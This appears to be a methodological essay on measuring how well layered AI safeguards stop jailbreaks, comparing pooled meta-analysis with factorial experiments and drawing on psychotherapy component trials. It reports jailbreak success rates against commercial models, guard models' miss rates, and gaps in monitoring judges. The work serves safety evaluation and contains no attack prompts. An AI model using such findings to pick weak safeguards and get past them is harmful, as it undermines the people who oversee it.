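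Safety benchmarks define harm differently. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that some label only the request, while others label the request together with its answer. It also notes that some measure whether an attack forces a model to comply, while others measure whether a response breaks a policy. Some requests treated as harmful are not harmful by any ordinary standard. For example, the 160 requests in the Llama 2 experiment include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, might break it in seven, and would not break it in two.

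A model should answer a harmless request, and a filter should let the request through. If a paper counts the answer as a successful attack, the model and the filter both appear to have failed on the same request. A few such requests in a benchmark would raise the measured correlation between the failures of every pair of safeguards tested on it.

The attacker's effort can change the results even more. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI tested commercial models with combinations of known jailbreak techniques. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were "universal" jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 expert-guided combinations, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of these attacks adapted to the model's responses, so the comparison leaves out the attackers who know most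 about a defence.

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of risk. Because of that cut-off, the number of universal jailbreaks is a poor measure of a safeguard's effect. A filter that reduced a jailbreak's success rate in one area from 95% to 76% would not change the number, but a reduction from 76% to 74% could lower it.

The target model changes a safeguard's effect too, as Karne found with Llama Guard behind Gemma and Qwen. Analysts who pool contrasts therefore have to check which safeguards researchers tested on which models. If researchers tested probes mostly on small open models and output filters mostly on large commercial ones, the measured difference between probes and filters partly reflects differences between the models.

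### "Monitor" is not one component

Matrix C codes every monitor as 1. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models at their default settings on 1,445 prompts. The Llama Guard models let through 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but detected only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. Karne set Llama Guard 3 to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and it detected 77% of directly worded harmful requests. If these detection rates are treated as the guard's effect with no other safeguard present, its log risk ratio is −1.47 from Karne's result and no better than −0.25 from Young's. The two studies used different prompts as well as different settings, but a table of components would list the same guard for both.

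Users often choose a guard's settings. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard platform that lets each user choose the unsafe categories and the sensitivity threshold. Performance also depends on the category of risk, and it varied widely between categories when *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models.

Scores also depend on whether the prompts are public or new. The most accurate guard in Young's test, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. The new prompts were probably also harder, since many disguised a harmful request as business or research, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In a meta-analysis, either explanation would make a guard look better in papers that use public prompts.

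An analyst could split the labels more finely. But ten guard models, each reading either requests or answers at one of three thresholds, make 60 components, and most of those would appear in one study or none. Broad labels have enough studies but average over very different safeguards. Chaimani and colleagues advise grouping treatments so that those under one label are as similar as possible and those under different labels are as different as possible. Kaczorowski and colleagues used fairly broad labels such as "digital exercise", although the treatments in their trials lasted from one day to one year. They also accepted each trial's own definition of "usual care".

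A compromise is to let each guard model have its own effect and assume that these effects vary around an average for the class:

$$\beta_{g}\sim N(\beta_{\text{monitor}},\,\sigma^2).$$

The estimates for guards with few studies then draw on data from the others, and σ measures how much the effects of guards with the same label vary. If the average log risk ratio were −0.9 and σ were 0.6, a new monitor could let through from 12% as many attacks as an undefended model to 32% more, even if the analyst knew both numbers exactly. The average would then be nearly useless for choosing a product, though it might still interest a regulator.

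### The same hundred prompts

Standard errors in medicine assume that different trials enrol different patients, but safety papers often reuse the same prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* takes its 100 harmful goals from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark that it says earlier papers also used. Young's public prompts include requests from the same benchmark. Twenty papers that each test 100 prompts may therefore contain only 100 different prompts in total.

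Suppose *K* papers each measure a safeguard's effect on the same *n* prompts. Let σ² here be the variance of the result for one prompt in one paper, and let ρ be the correlation between two papers' results for the same prompt. The variance of the pooled average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\left[1+(K-1)\rho\right].$$

The usual calculation leaves out the bracket. With 20 papers, 100 prompts and a ρ of 0.5, the bracket equals 10.5, so the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 3.2. The 2,000 results carry as much information as 190 independent ones, and adding more papers could not raise that above 200. Differences in difficulty that affect both arms equally cancel in a contrast, so ρ may be lower, but even at 0.1 the standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7.

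Random effects do not solve the problem of shared prompts. Papers that use the same prompts tend to agree because they share those prompts' quirks, so the estimated variance between studies is too low and the agreement looks like independent replication. Attackers can write other prompts, so correcting for the overlap is unnecessary only if the analyst wants to know about those particular 100.

### Results that favour new defences

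Spineli, Kalyvas and colleagues describe one interpretation of transitivity, in which treatments are missing from a trial for reasons unrelated to their benefits or harms. Researchers who propose new defences have a strong incentive to violate this assumption. They choose the attacks, the target model and the rival defences, and may leave out a combination that performs badly.

*Distilling Information from a Flood* (Henderson and Brunskill, 2018) proposed meta-analysis for machine learning and noted that researchers want to beat existing methods, so they look for conditions in which those methods do poorly. Pooled results for methods that appear only as baselines would therefore give something like a lower bound on performance.

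A defence usually appears first in its inventors' paper and later as a baseline in papers proposing rival defences. An analyst can estimate its effect separately from each group of papers. A large gap between the estimates would suggest that the choice of test conditions affects the results. Neither estimate is neutral, and averaging them would remove the bias only if the inventors overstated the effect as much as their rivals understated it.

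Reviewers in medicine can also search trial registries for results that were never published. Kaczorowski and colleagues found ten trials without published results and 32 still under way. Safeguard research has no comparable register. The other common check, plotting results to compare small studies with large ones, would seldom work for safeguards because there are so few papers per comparison. Kaczorowski and colleagues could not use it at all because every comparison had fewer than ten trials.

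### What evaluations of deployed systems contain

Companies know which safeguards they run and can switch them off, so they could supply the contrasts that outside researchers cannot. Anthropic's 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, described earlier, comes close. Its four arms give three contrasts, enough for the additive model to estimate the effects of harmlessness training and each of the two classifiers. But the additive model would fit the results perfectly even if the safeguards interacted. No arm tests a classifier on the helpful-only model, and none tests the output classifier without the input one, so both classifier estimates include any interaction with the safeguards already in place.

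Tests of finished products do not compare the same product with and without a given safeguard. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training, filters or monitors could each explain the difference, and outsiders cannot turn any of them off to check. The report sensibly recommends independent filters on inputs and outputs, but comparing whole products cannot show how much protection either filter would add.

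A developer that doesn't want to publish how often attacks succeed could publish only the ratios between arms and their covariance matrix, which are enough to fit the model.

### Repairing the comparison

Spineli, Kalyvas and colleagues list three options when transitivity is doubtful: adjusting for the effect modifiers, splitting the network into parts where the assumption is reasonable, or not pooling. Adjustment needs more papers than the field is likely to have, because letting each of five study features change the effect of each of ten safeguards adds 50 parameters to the model.

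Kaczorowski and colleagues simplified their model by assuming that a feature such as age changes the effect of every active treatment by the same amount. That would be a poor assumption for attack type, because the guard model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* nearly stopped working when the attack changed, while the refusal prompt began to work.

Correcting for the grader is more practical. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

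$$\alpha=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

For the bundle with a reported rate of 12%, this correction recovers the true rate of 2.5%. When success is rare, though, a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. An analyst who believed *f* was 8% instead of 10% would get 4.9%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged answers that humans confirm, which removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that the grader missed.

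Ratings of bias can show which papers deserve less trust. Kaczorowski and colleagues rated 29 of their 45 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because patients knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own pain. Reviewers could rate safeguard studies in a similar way, based on whether the authors tested their own product, tuned its threshold on the test prompts, or used a grader that could recognise a blocked response. Ratings help less when most of the evidence is weak. Kaczorowski and colleagues had planned to repeat the analysis without the high-risk trials, but too few connected trials would have remained.

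I think pooling is defensible today only for a narrow set of papers: within-paper contrasts for one kind of guard, with success counted per attempt, similar attacks and similar target models. Logs of individual attempts would widen that set more than any statistical adjustment. With them, an analyst could grade every answer again with one grader, apply one definition of success, drop requests that are not harmful and allow for shared prompts. To be usable, a paper should report:

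- **Arms:** the number of attempts and successes in every arm, including the one without the safeguard, and whether all arms received the same attacks.
- **Success:** the number of tries per request, and whether the rate counts attempts or requests.
- **Grader:** its version and instructions, with its error rates against human labels in each arm.
- **Requests:** the source and an identifier for each one.
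- **Attacker:** the search budget, and which version of the system the attacker could practise on.
- **Safeguards:** the version, threshold, position and order of each, and how many harmless requests each one blocks.
- **Target:** the exact model, and any protection from the provider that the researchers could not remove.
- **Log:** the request, arm, answer and verdict for every attempt, with controlled access where the answers are dangerous.

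## Would a designed experiment answer the question better than pooling papers?

A designed experiment removes most of these comparison problems because one team runs every arm with the same model, attacks and grader. The usual design for separating the parts of a bundle is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination. With three safeguards, each on or off, there are eight arms: no safeguards, R, F, M, R+F, R+M, F+M and R+F+M.

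Eight results are just enough to estimate the undefended rate, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one interaction among all three safeguards. The main effect of the monitor is the average of four contrasts. If *y* is the logarithm of an arm's attack success rate, it is

$$\tfrac14\big[(y_M-y_0)+(y_{RM}-y_R)+(y_{FM}-y_F)+(y_{RFM}-y_{RF})\big].$$

Every arm helps to estimate every effect. With 500 attacks in each of the eight arms, the experiment compares 2,000 runs with the monitor against 2,000 without it, and the same 4,000 runs provide equally large comparisons for the filter and for refusal training. Three separate two-arm experiments of that size would need 12,000 runs and could not measure interactions. But if the arms are equally precise, a pairwise interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so estimating it equally well takes four times as many attacks.

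### Running half the arms

The number of arms doubles with each added safeguard, so ten safeguards need 1,024. A fractional factorial experiment runs only a chosen subset of these arms. The half-size version for three safeguards has the arms R, F, M and R+F+M. In the table, +1 means that a safeguard is present and −1 that it is absent, and the last column is the product of the R and F entries.

| Arm | R | F | M | R × F |
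|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| M | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| R+F+M | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The columns for M and R × F are identical, so these four arms cannot distinguish the monitor's effect from an interaction between refusal training and the filter. Suppose the log risk ratios are −1.0 for R, −0.8 for F and −1.5 for M, and that R and F catch some of the same attacks, which gives them an interaction of +0.6. The full bundle then comes to −2.7. Comparing the two arms that have a monitor with the two that don't gives

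$$\frac{-1.5-2.7}{2}-\frac{-1.0-0.8}{2}=-1.2.$$

The monitor doesn't interact with the other safeguards in this example, but it appears to let through 30% of attacks instead of the true 22%. The other half of the design (no safeguards, R+F, R+M and F+M) has an error in the opposite direction, with an estimate of −1.8. The two halves together give the correct value of −1.5.

With four or more safeguards, a team can test a subset of the combinations, chosen so that main effects are confounded only with interactions among three or more safeguards, which are often small. No half-size design can do that for three safeguards, so all eight arms are worth running.

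### Three meanings of "contribution"

Even a complete factorial experiment doesn't give a safeguard a single contribution. In Yang's study, two judge models each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%. The natural logarithm of the miss rate falls from 0 with no judge to −2.25 with either judge and −2.96 with both, so a judge's contribution depends on whether the other is already in use.

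| Contribution of one judge | Log scale | Share it lets through | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | −2.25 | 10.5% | Which check to install first |
| Added last | −0.70 | about half | Whether to keep or buy a second check |
| Average over all orders | −1.48 | 23% | How to divide credit for the pair |

The second judge's effect when used alone also matters to a developer who worries that an attacker will disable every other safeguard. A developer deciding whether the second judge is worth its cost needs its effect when added to all the other safeguards, which is much smaller.

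The average over all orders is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a coalition among its members. The calculation adds the safeguards one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. With two judges there are two orders, so the value is halfway between −2.25 and −0.70. The two judges' values always add up to the effect of the whole bundle, here −2.96. Adding the effect each judge has alone would predict that the pair misses 1.1% of dangerous actions, and adding the effect each has when added last would predict 24%.

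Three safeguards can be added in six orders. The monitor is added first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after the filter and once after refusal training. The Shapley value therefore gives a weight of one third each to the monitor's effect alone and its effect when added last, and one sixth each to its two effects when added second. The factorial main effect gives each of these four effects a weight of one quarter, so it generally differs from the Shapley value when there are more than two safeguards.

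A Shapley value is a fair way to split a budget or a bonus between two teams, but it describes a share of one particular bundle. If a developer ran the same judge twice, each copy's value would be half of −2.25, or about −1.1, and with a third copy it would be −0.75, although the judge had not changed. The value also gives the wrong prediction for Yang's rule layer combined with the Opus judge. The rule layer alone missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, and adding the judge's −1.48 predicts that the two together miss 3.1%. They missed 1.3%, because the rules overlap with the Opus judge far less than the other judge does.

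A safeguard's effect when added last also depends on the rest of the bundle. When requests for human review counted as catches, the Haiku, Opus and Sonnet judges each caught nothing new when added to the other three. GPT-5.5 caught 21 dangerous actions that the other three missed, eight of them by flagging them for human review. A developer could drop any one of the first three judges without losing coverage on these cases, but dropping all three might reduce it.

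An additive model fitted to papers gives yet another average, weighted by whichever comparisons researchers happened to publish.

### What pooled estimates found for panic disorder

Medicine has used component estimates to design treatments the longest. *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* (Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) pooled 72 studies with 4,064 participants and divided the treatments into 12 components. Muscle relaxation was the component most clearly associated with lower odds of remission. Face-to-face delivery and interoceptive exposure, in which patients deliberately bring on the bodily sensations they fear, appeared to help, although the intervals for remission were wide.

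Pompoli and colleagues multiplied the component estimates and estimated that the odds of remission with the best package were 7.69 times those with the worst (95% interval 1.75 to 33.33). Therapists could offer either package as evidence-based cognitive-behavioural therapy. The odds with the best package were 2.33 times those with a package that therapists might commonly deliver (1.01 to 5.26). These ratios depend on the model's assumption of additivity as well as on the trial data. The team tested six plausible interactions and found none statistically significant, but they warn that their data had little power to detect any.

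Pompoli and colleagues also suggest that weak components may do harm by taking time away from better ones, although all components except virtual-reality exposure looked better than a waiting list on both remission and response. If weak components do take time from better ones, the effect of relaxation depends on what it displaces, which an additive model does not represent. AI monitors that share one limit on false alarms compete in much the same way.

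### Component estimates for depression meet factorial trials

Internet therapy for depression offers a better test because researchers have both pooled trials of its components and randomised the components themselves. *Dismantling, optimising and personalising internet cognitive-behavioural therapy for depression* (Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 trials, with individual patients' data for 48 of them. Depression was measured with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Adding behavioural activation, which schedules enjoyable activities, lowered the score by an estimated 1.83 points, while adding relaxation raised it by an estimated 1.20. Cognitive restructuring, which teaches people to challenge negative thoughts, raised it by an estimated 0.30, with an interval that included zero. The team suggested that future packages include behavioural activation, leave out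 relaxation, and probably leave out cognitive restructuring too.

Three large factorial trials have since reported results for similar components. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with negative numbers favouring the component.

| Component | Pooled estimate, Furukawa and colleagues | Watkins and colleagues, 767 adults | Sakata and colleagues, 1,093 students | RESiLIENT, 3,936 adults |
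|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.13) | No main effect | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.08) | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.27) |
| Cognitive restructuring | +0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | No main effect | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.10) | −0.27 (−0.37 to −0.16) |
| Relaxation | +0.20 (0.03 to 0.38) | No main effect | Not tested | Not tested |

In the IMPROVE-2 trial, published in 2023, Watkins, Newbold and colleagues tested seven components in 32 arms, a quarter of the 128 possible combinations. Their participants scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9, so they resemble the patients in the pooled trials (average 13) more closely than participants in the other two studies do. Yet the pooled estimates matched this trial's results least well. Activity scheduling, the nearest equivalent of behavioural activation, lowered the score by no more than 0.09 points after treatment. The researchers coded each component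 as −1 or +1, so the published figure might be only half of the difference between having the component and not having it. Even doubled, it is about a tenth of the pooled estimate of 1.83. Only absorption training, which encourages people to immerse themselves in rewarding experiences, had a significant effect, and only at the six-month follow-up.

In *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students*, Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues (2022) tested all 32 combinations of five skills and found that none had a significant effect. The students had mild symptoms, many took part during the pandemic, and all received psychoeducation, encouraging emails and weekly questionnaires. Only 61% of students assigned all five skills completed the last one.

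*Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025) reports the largest trial, RESiLIENT, which contained four 2 × 2 factorial trials. Each paired behavioural activation with another skill, because behavioural activation had ranked first in the pooled analysis. It ranked first again in RESiLIENT. But cognitive restructuring worked about as well as the remaining skills, although the pooled analysis had suggested leaving it out.

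Much of that second disagreement comes from the comparison group. The table compares each group with people waiting for treatment. Problem solving alone had an effect of −0.52 and behavioural activation alone −0.65, but the two together had an effect of −0.67, far less than the sum of −1.17. Each skill's effect includes the benefit of using an app at all, so the sum counts that benefit twice. Against a stricter comparison group, who filled in a weekly questionnaire on the same app, problem solving had an effect of −0.16 and the combination −0.31, both 0.36 smaller. If the effects in the other arms shift by the same amount, the interaction falls from +0.50 to about +0.14, and the main effects shrink to about −0.20 for behavioural activation and −0.09 for cognitive restructuring, both inside the pooled intervals.

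Diminishing returns might also explain part of the difference between the trials. On average, a skill was added to two others in Sakata and colleagues' design and to three in Watkins and colleagues' design. In RESiLIENT, adding problem solving to behavioural activation gained only 0.02 after six weeks, so main effects near zero are unsurprising when most participants already receive several skills. But Sakata and colleagues looked for pairwise interactions and found no notable ones. A factorial experiment on ten safeguards would have the same problem, since its main effects would mostly describe adding a safeguard to four or five others.

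Standardising the effects also makes the pooled estimate look more accurate than it was. Furukawa and colleagues divided by a standard deviation of 6 points, but scores vary less among people with mild symptoms. In raw points, behavioural activation lowered the students' scores by 0.17, while the pooled estimate was 1.83.

I think this record moderately supports using pooled estimates to decide what to test first, but gives very little reason to trust their sizes. A pooled analysis preserves the randomisation within each trial, but developers chose which components to combine in each programme, and those choices weren't randomised. For example, relaxation appeared in 48% of the arms without human encouragement or guidance and in 20% of those with both. The model adjusts for encouragement and guidance, but it can't adjust for every other way in which the programmes without them were worse.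 A factorial trial avoids this problem by randomising which participants get relaxation.

Adding pooled estimates together is riskier still. In *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) combined the components that looked most effective across 16 trials and predicted a 16.3-point reduction in fatigue relative to non-specific treatment. No delivery format of the complete therapy had reduced fatigue by more than 7.5 points relative to minimal care. Cognitive restructuring, one of the recommended components, was in 20 of the 21 therapy arms, so there was little evidence about how the therapy works without it. The researchers call for prospective tests of the components and their interactions.

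### The case for running the arms

Designed experiments are much easier to run on AI safeguards than on therapies. RESiLIENT took 17 months to enrol its participants. Yang collected three judges' verdicts on 1,119 actions in 112 batches. Those judges, a fourth judge and the rule layer form 31 possible bundles, and a team that has recorded every verdict can calculate each bundle's result without running it. This works when every check reads the same text and can only block. A safeguard that rewrites the prompt has to be tested in separate experimental arms, and testing against an attacker who adapts requires a new search for attacks on each bundle.

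Even cheap runs need careful records. In 50 of the 112 batches for Yang's Opus judge, the provider used a model version that Yang had not requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field recording which model had answered. A factorial experiment on hosted models could easily end up comparing two versions of a judge under a single label.

I see little reason for a developer with three filters and monitors of its own to pool papers before testing all eight combinations of them. The experiment would show the developer how these safeguards interact for its own model, thresholds and attacks, which no weighted average of results from other people's systems can do.

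### Where pooling still has a use

Outside researchers often cannot run those arms because they cannot switch off a commercial provider's safeguards. Even a developer needs a second version of the model for the arms without refusal training. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* leaves training-stage defences out of scope. A practical compromise is to treat each trained model as fixed and run a complete factorial experiment on the external safeguards around it. Repeating the experiment on several models would show whether the filter's effect differs between them, but not which part of the training caused any difference.

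The number of possible bundles also limits a designed experiment. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* covers 15 defences, which could form 32,767 non-empty bundles before counting different orders. To reduce that number, it first ranks defences and combinations within each pipeline stage by how little they harm ordinary answers. It keeps up to four configurations in each size group, tests those against five attacks, and then combines the preferred ones across stages. This saves a great many runs, but it can miss a safeguard that looks unimpressive within its own stage even though it would have stopped attacks the others let through.

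A pooled model could help choose which of the discarded bundles to test. It also covers more AI models and attacks than one laboratory is likely to test. Its estimates would have all the problems of published comparisons, but an error would do far less harm in choosing the next experiment than in deciding which safeguard to remove.

### Predicting bundles before testing them

The two approaches work best together when an experiment tests the pooled model's predictions. A team would fit the additive model to some bundles, then use it to predict the attack success rates of others. It should hold out whole bundles rather than a random tenth of the attacks from each, because otherwise the model would be fitted to data from every bundle it has to predict. The team should record its predictions before running the tests.

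In Yang's data, for example, an additive model fitted to the results for single checks is almost exactly right about the rules and the Opus judge together, but its prediction for the Opus and Haiku judges together is too low by a factor of nearly five. Even the crude assumption that a second check adds nothing does better for the two judges, since it is off by a factor of only two. The next runs should therefore test pairs of judges. The team could fit an interaction term to some of those pairs, predict the rest, and keep the term only if it improves the predictions.

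The held-out tests need to be large. If the model predicts that 2% of attacks will get through, 500 attacks would produce about ten successes, and the prediction would have to be off by a factor of roughly 1.9 for the error to be distinguishable from chance. With 5,000 attacks, an error of about 20% would be detectable. It makes sense to test bundles that somebody might deploy, especially where the prediction is uncertain or similar bundles have already gone wrong.

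The half-size design becomes useful again when a prediction for three safeguards fails, because a team that has already run R, F, M and R+F+M can add the other four arms to separate the monitor's effect from the interaction between refusal training and the filter.

The bundle with the best predicted result will usually do somewhat worse than predicted, because picking the best prediction favours bundles whose estimates were too favourable by chance. The protocol *Implementing multifactorial psychotherapy research in online virtual environments (IMPROVE-2)* handles this by treating the factorial trial as a screening experiment. Researchers would then build an improved package from the components that worked and compare it with recommended treatments in a new randomised trial. The equivalent for safeguards is to test the chosen bundle against the current one, using new prompts and attackers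 who have had time to practise on both.
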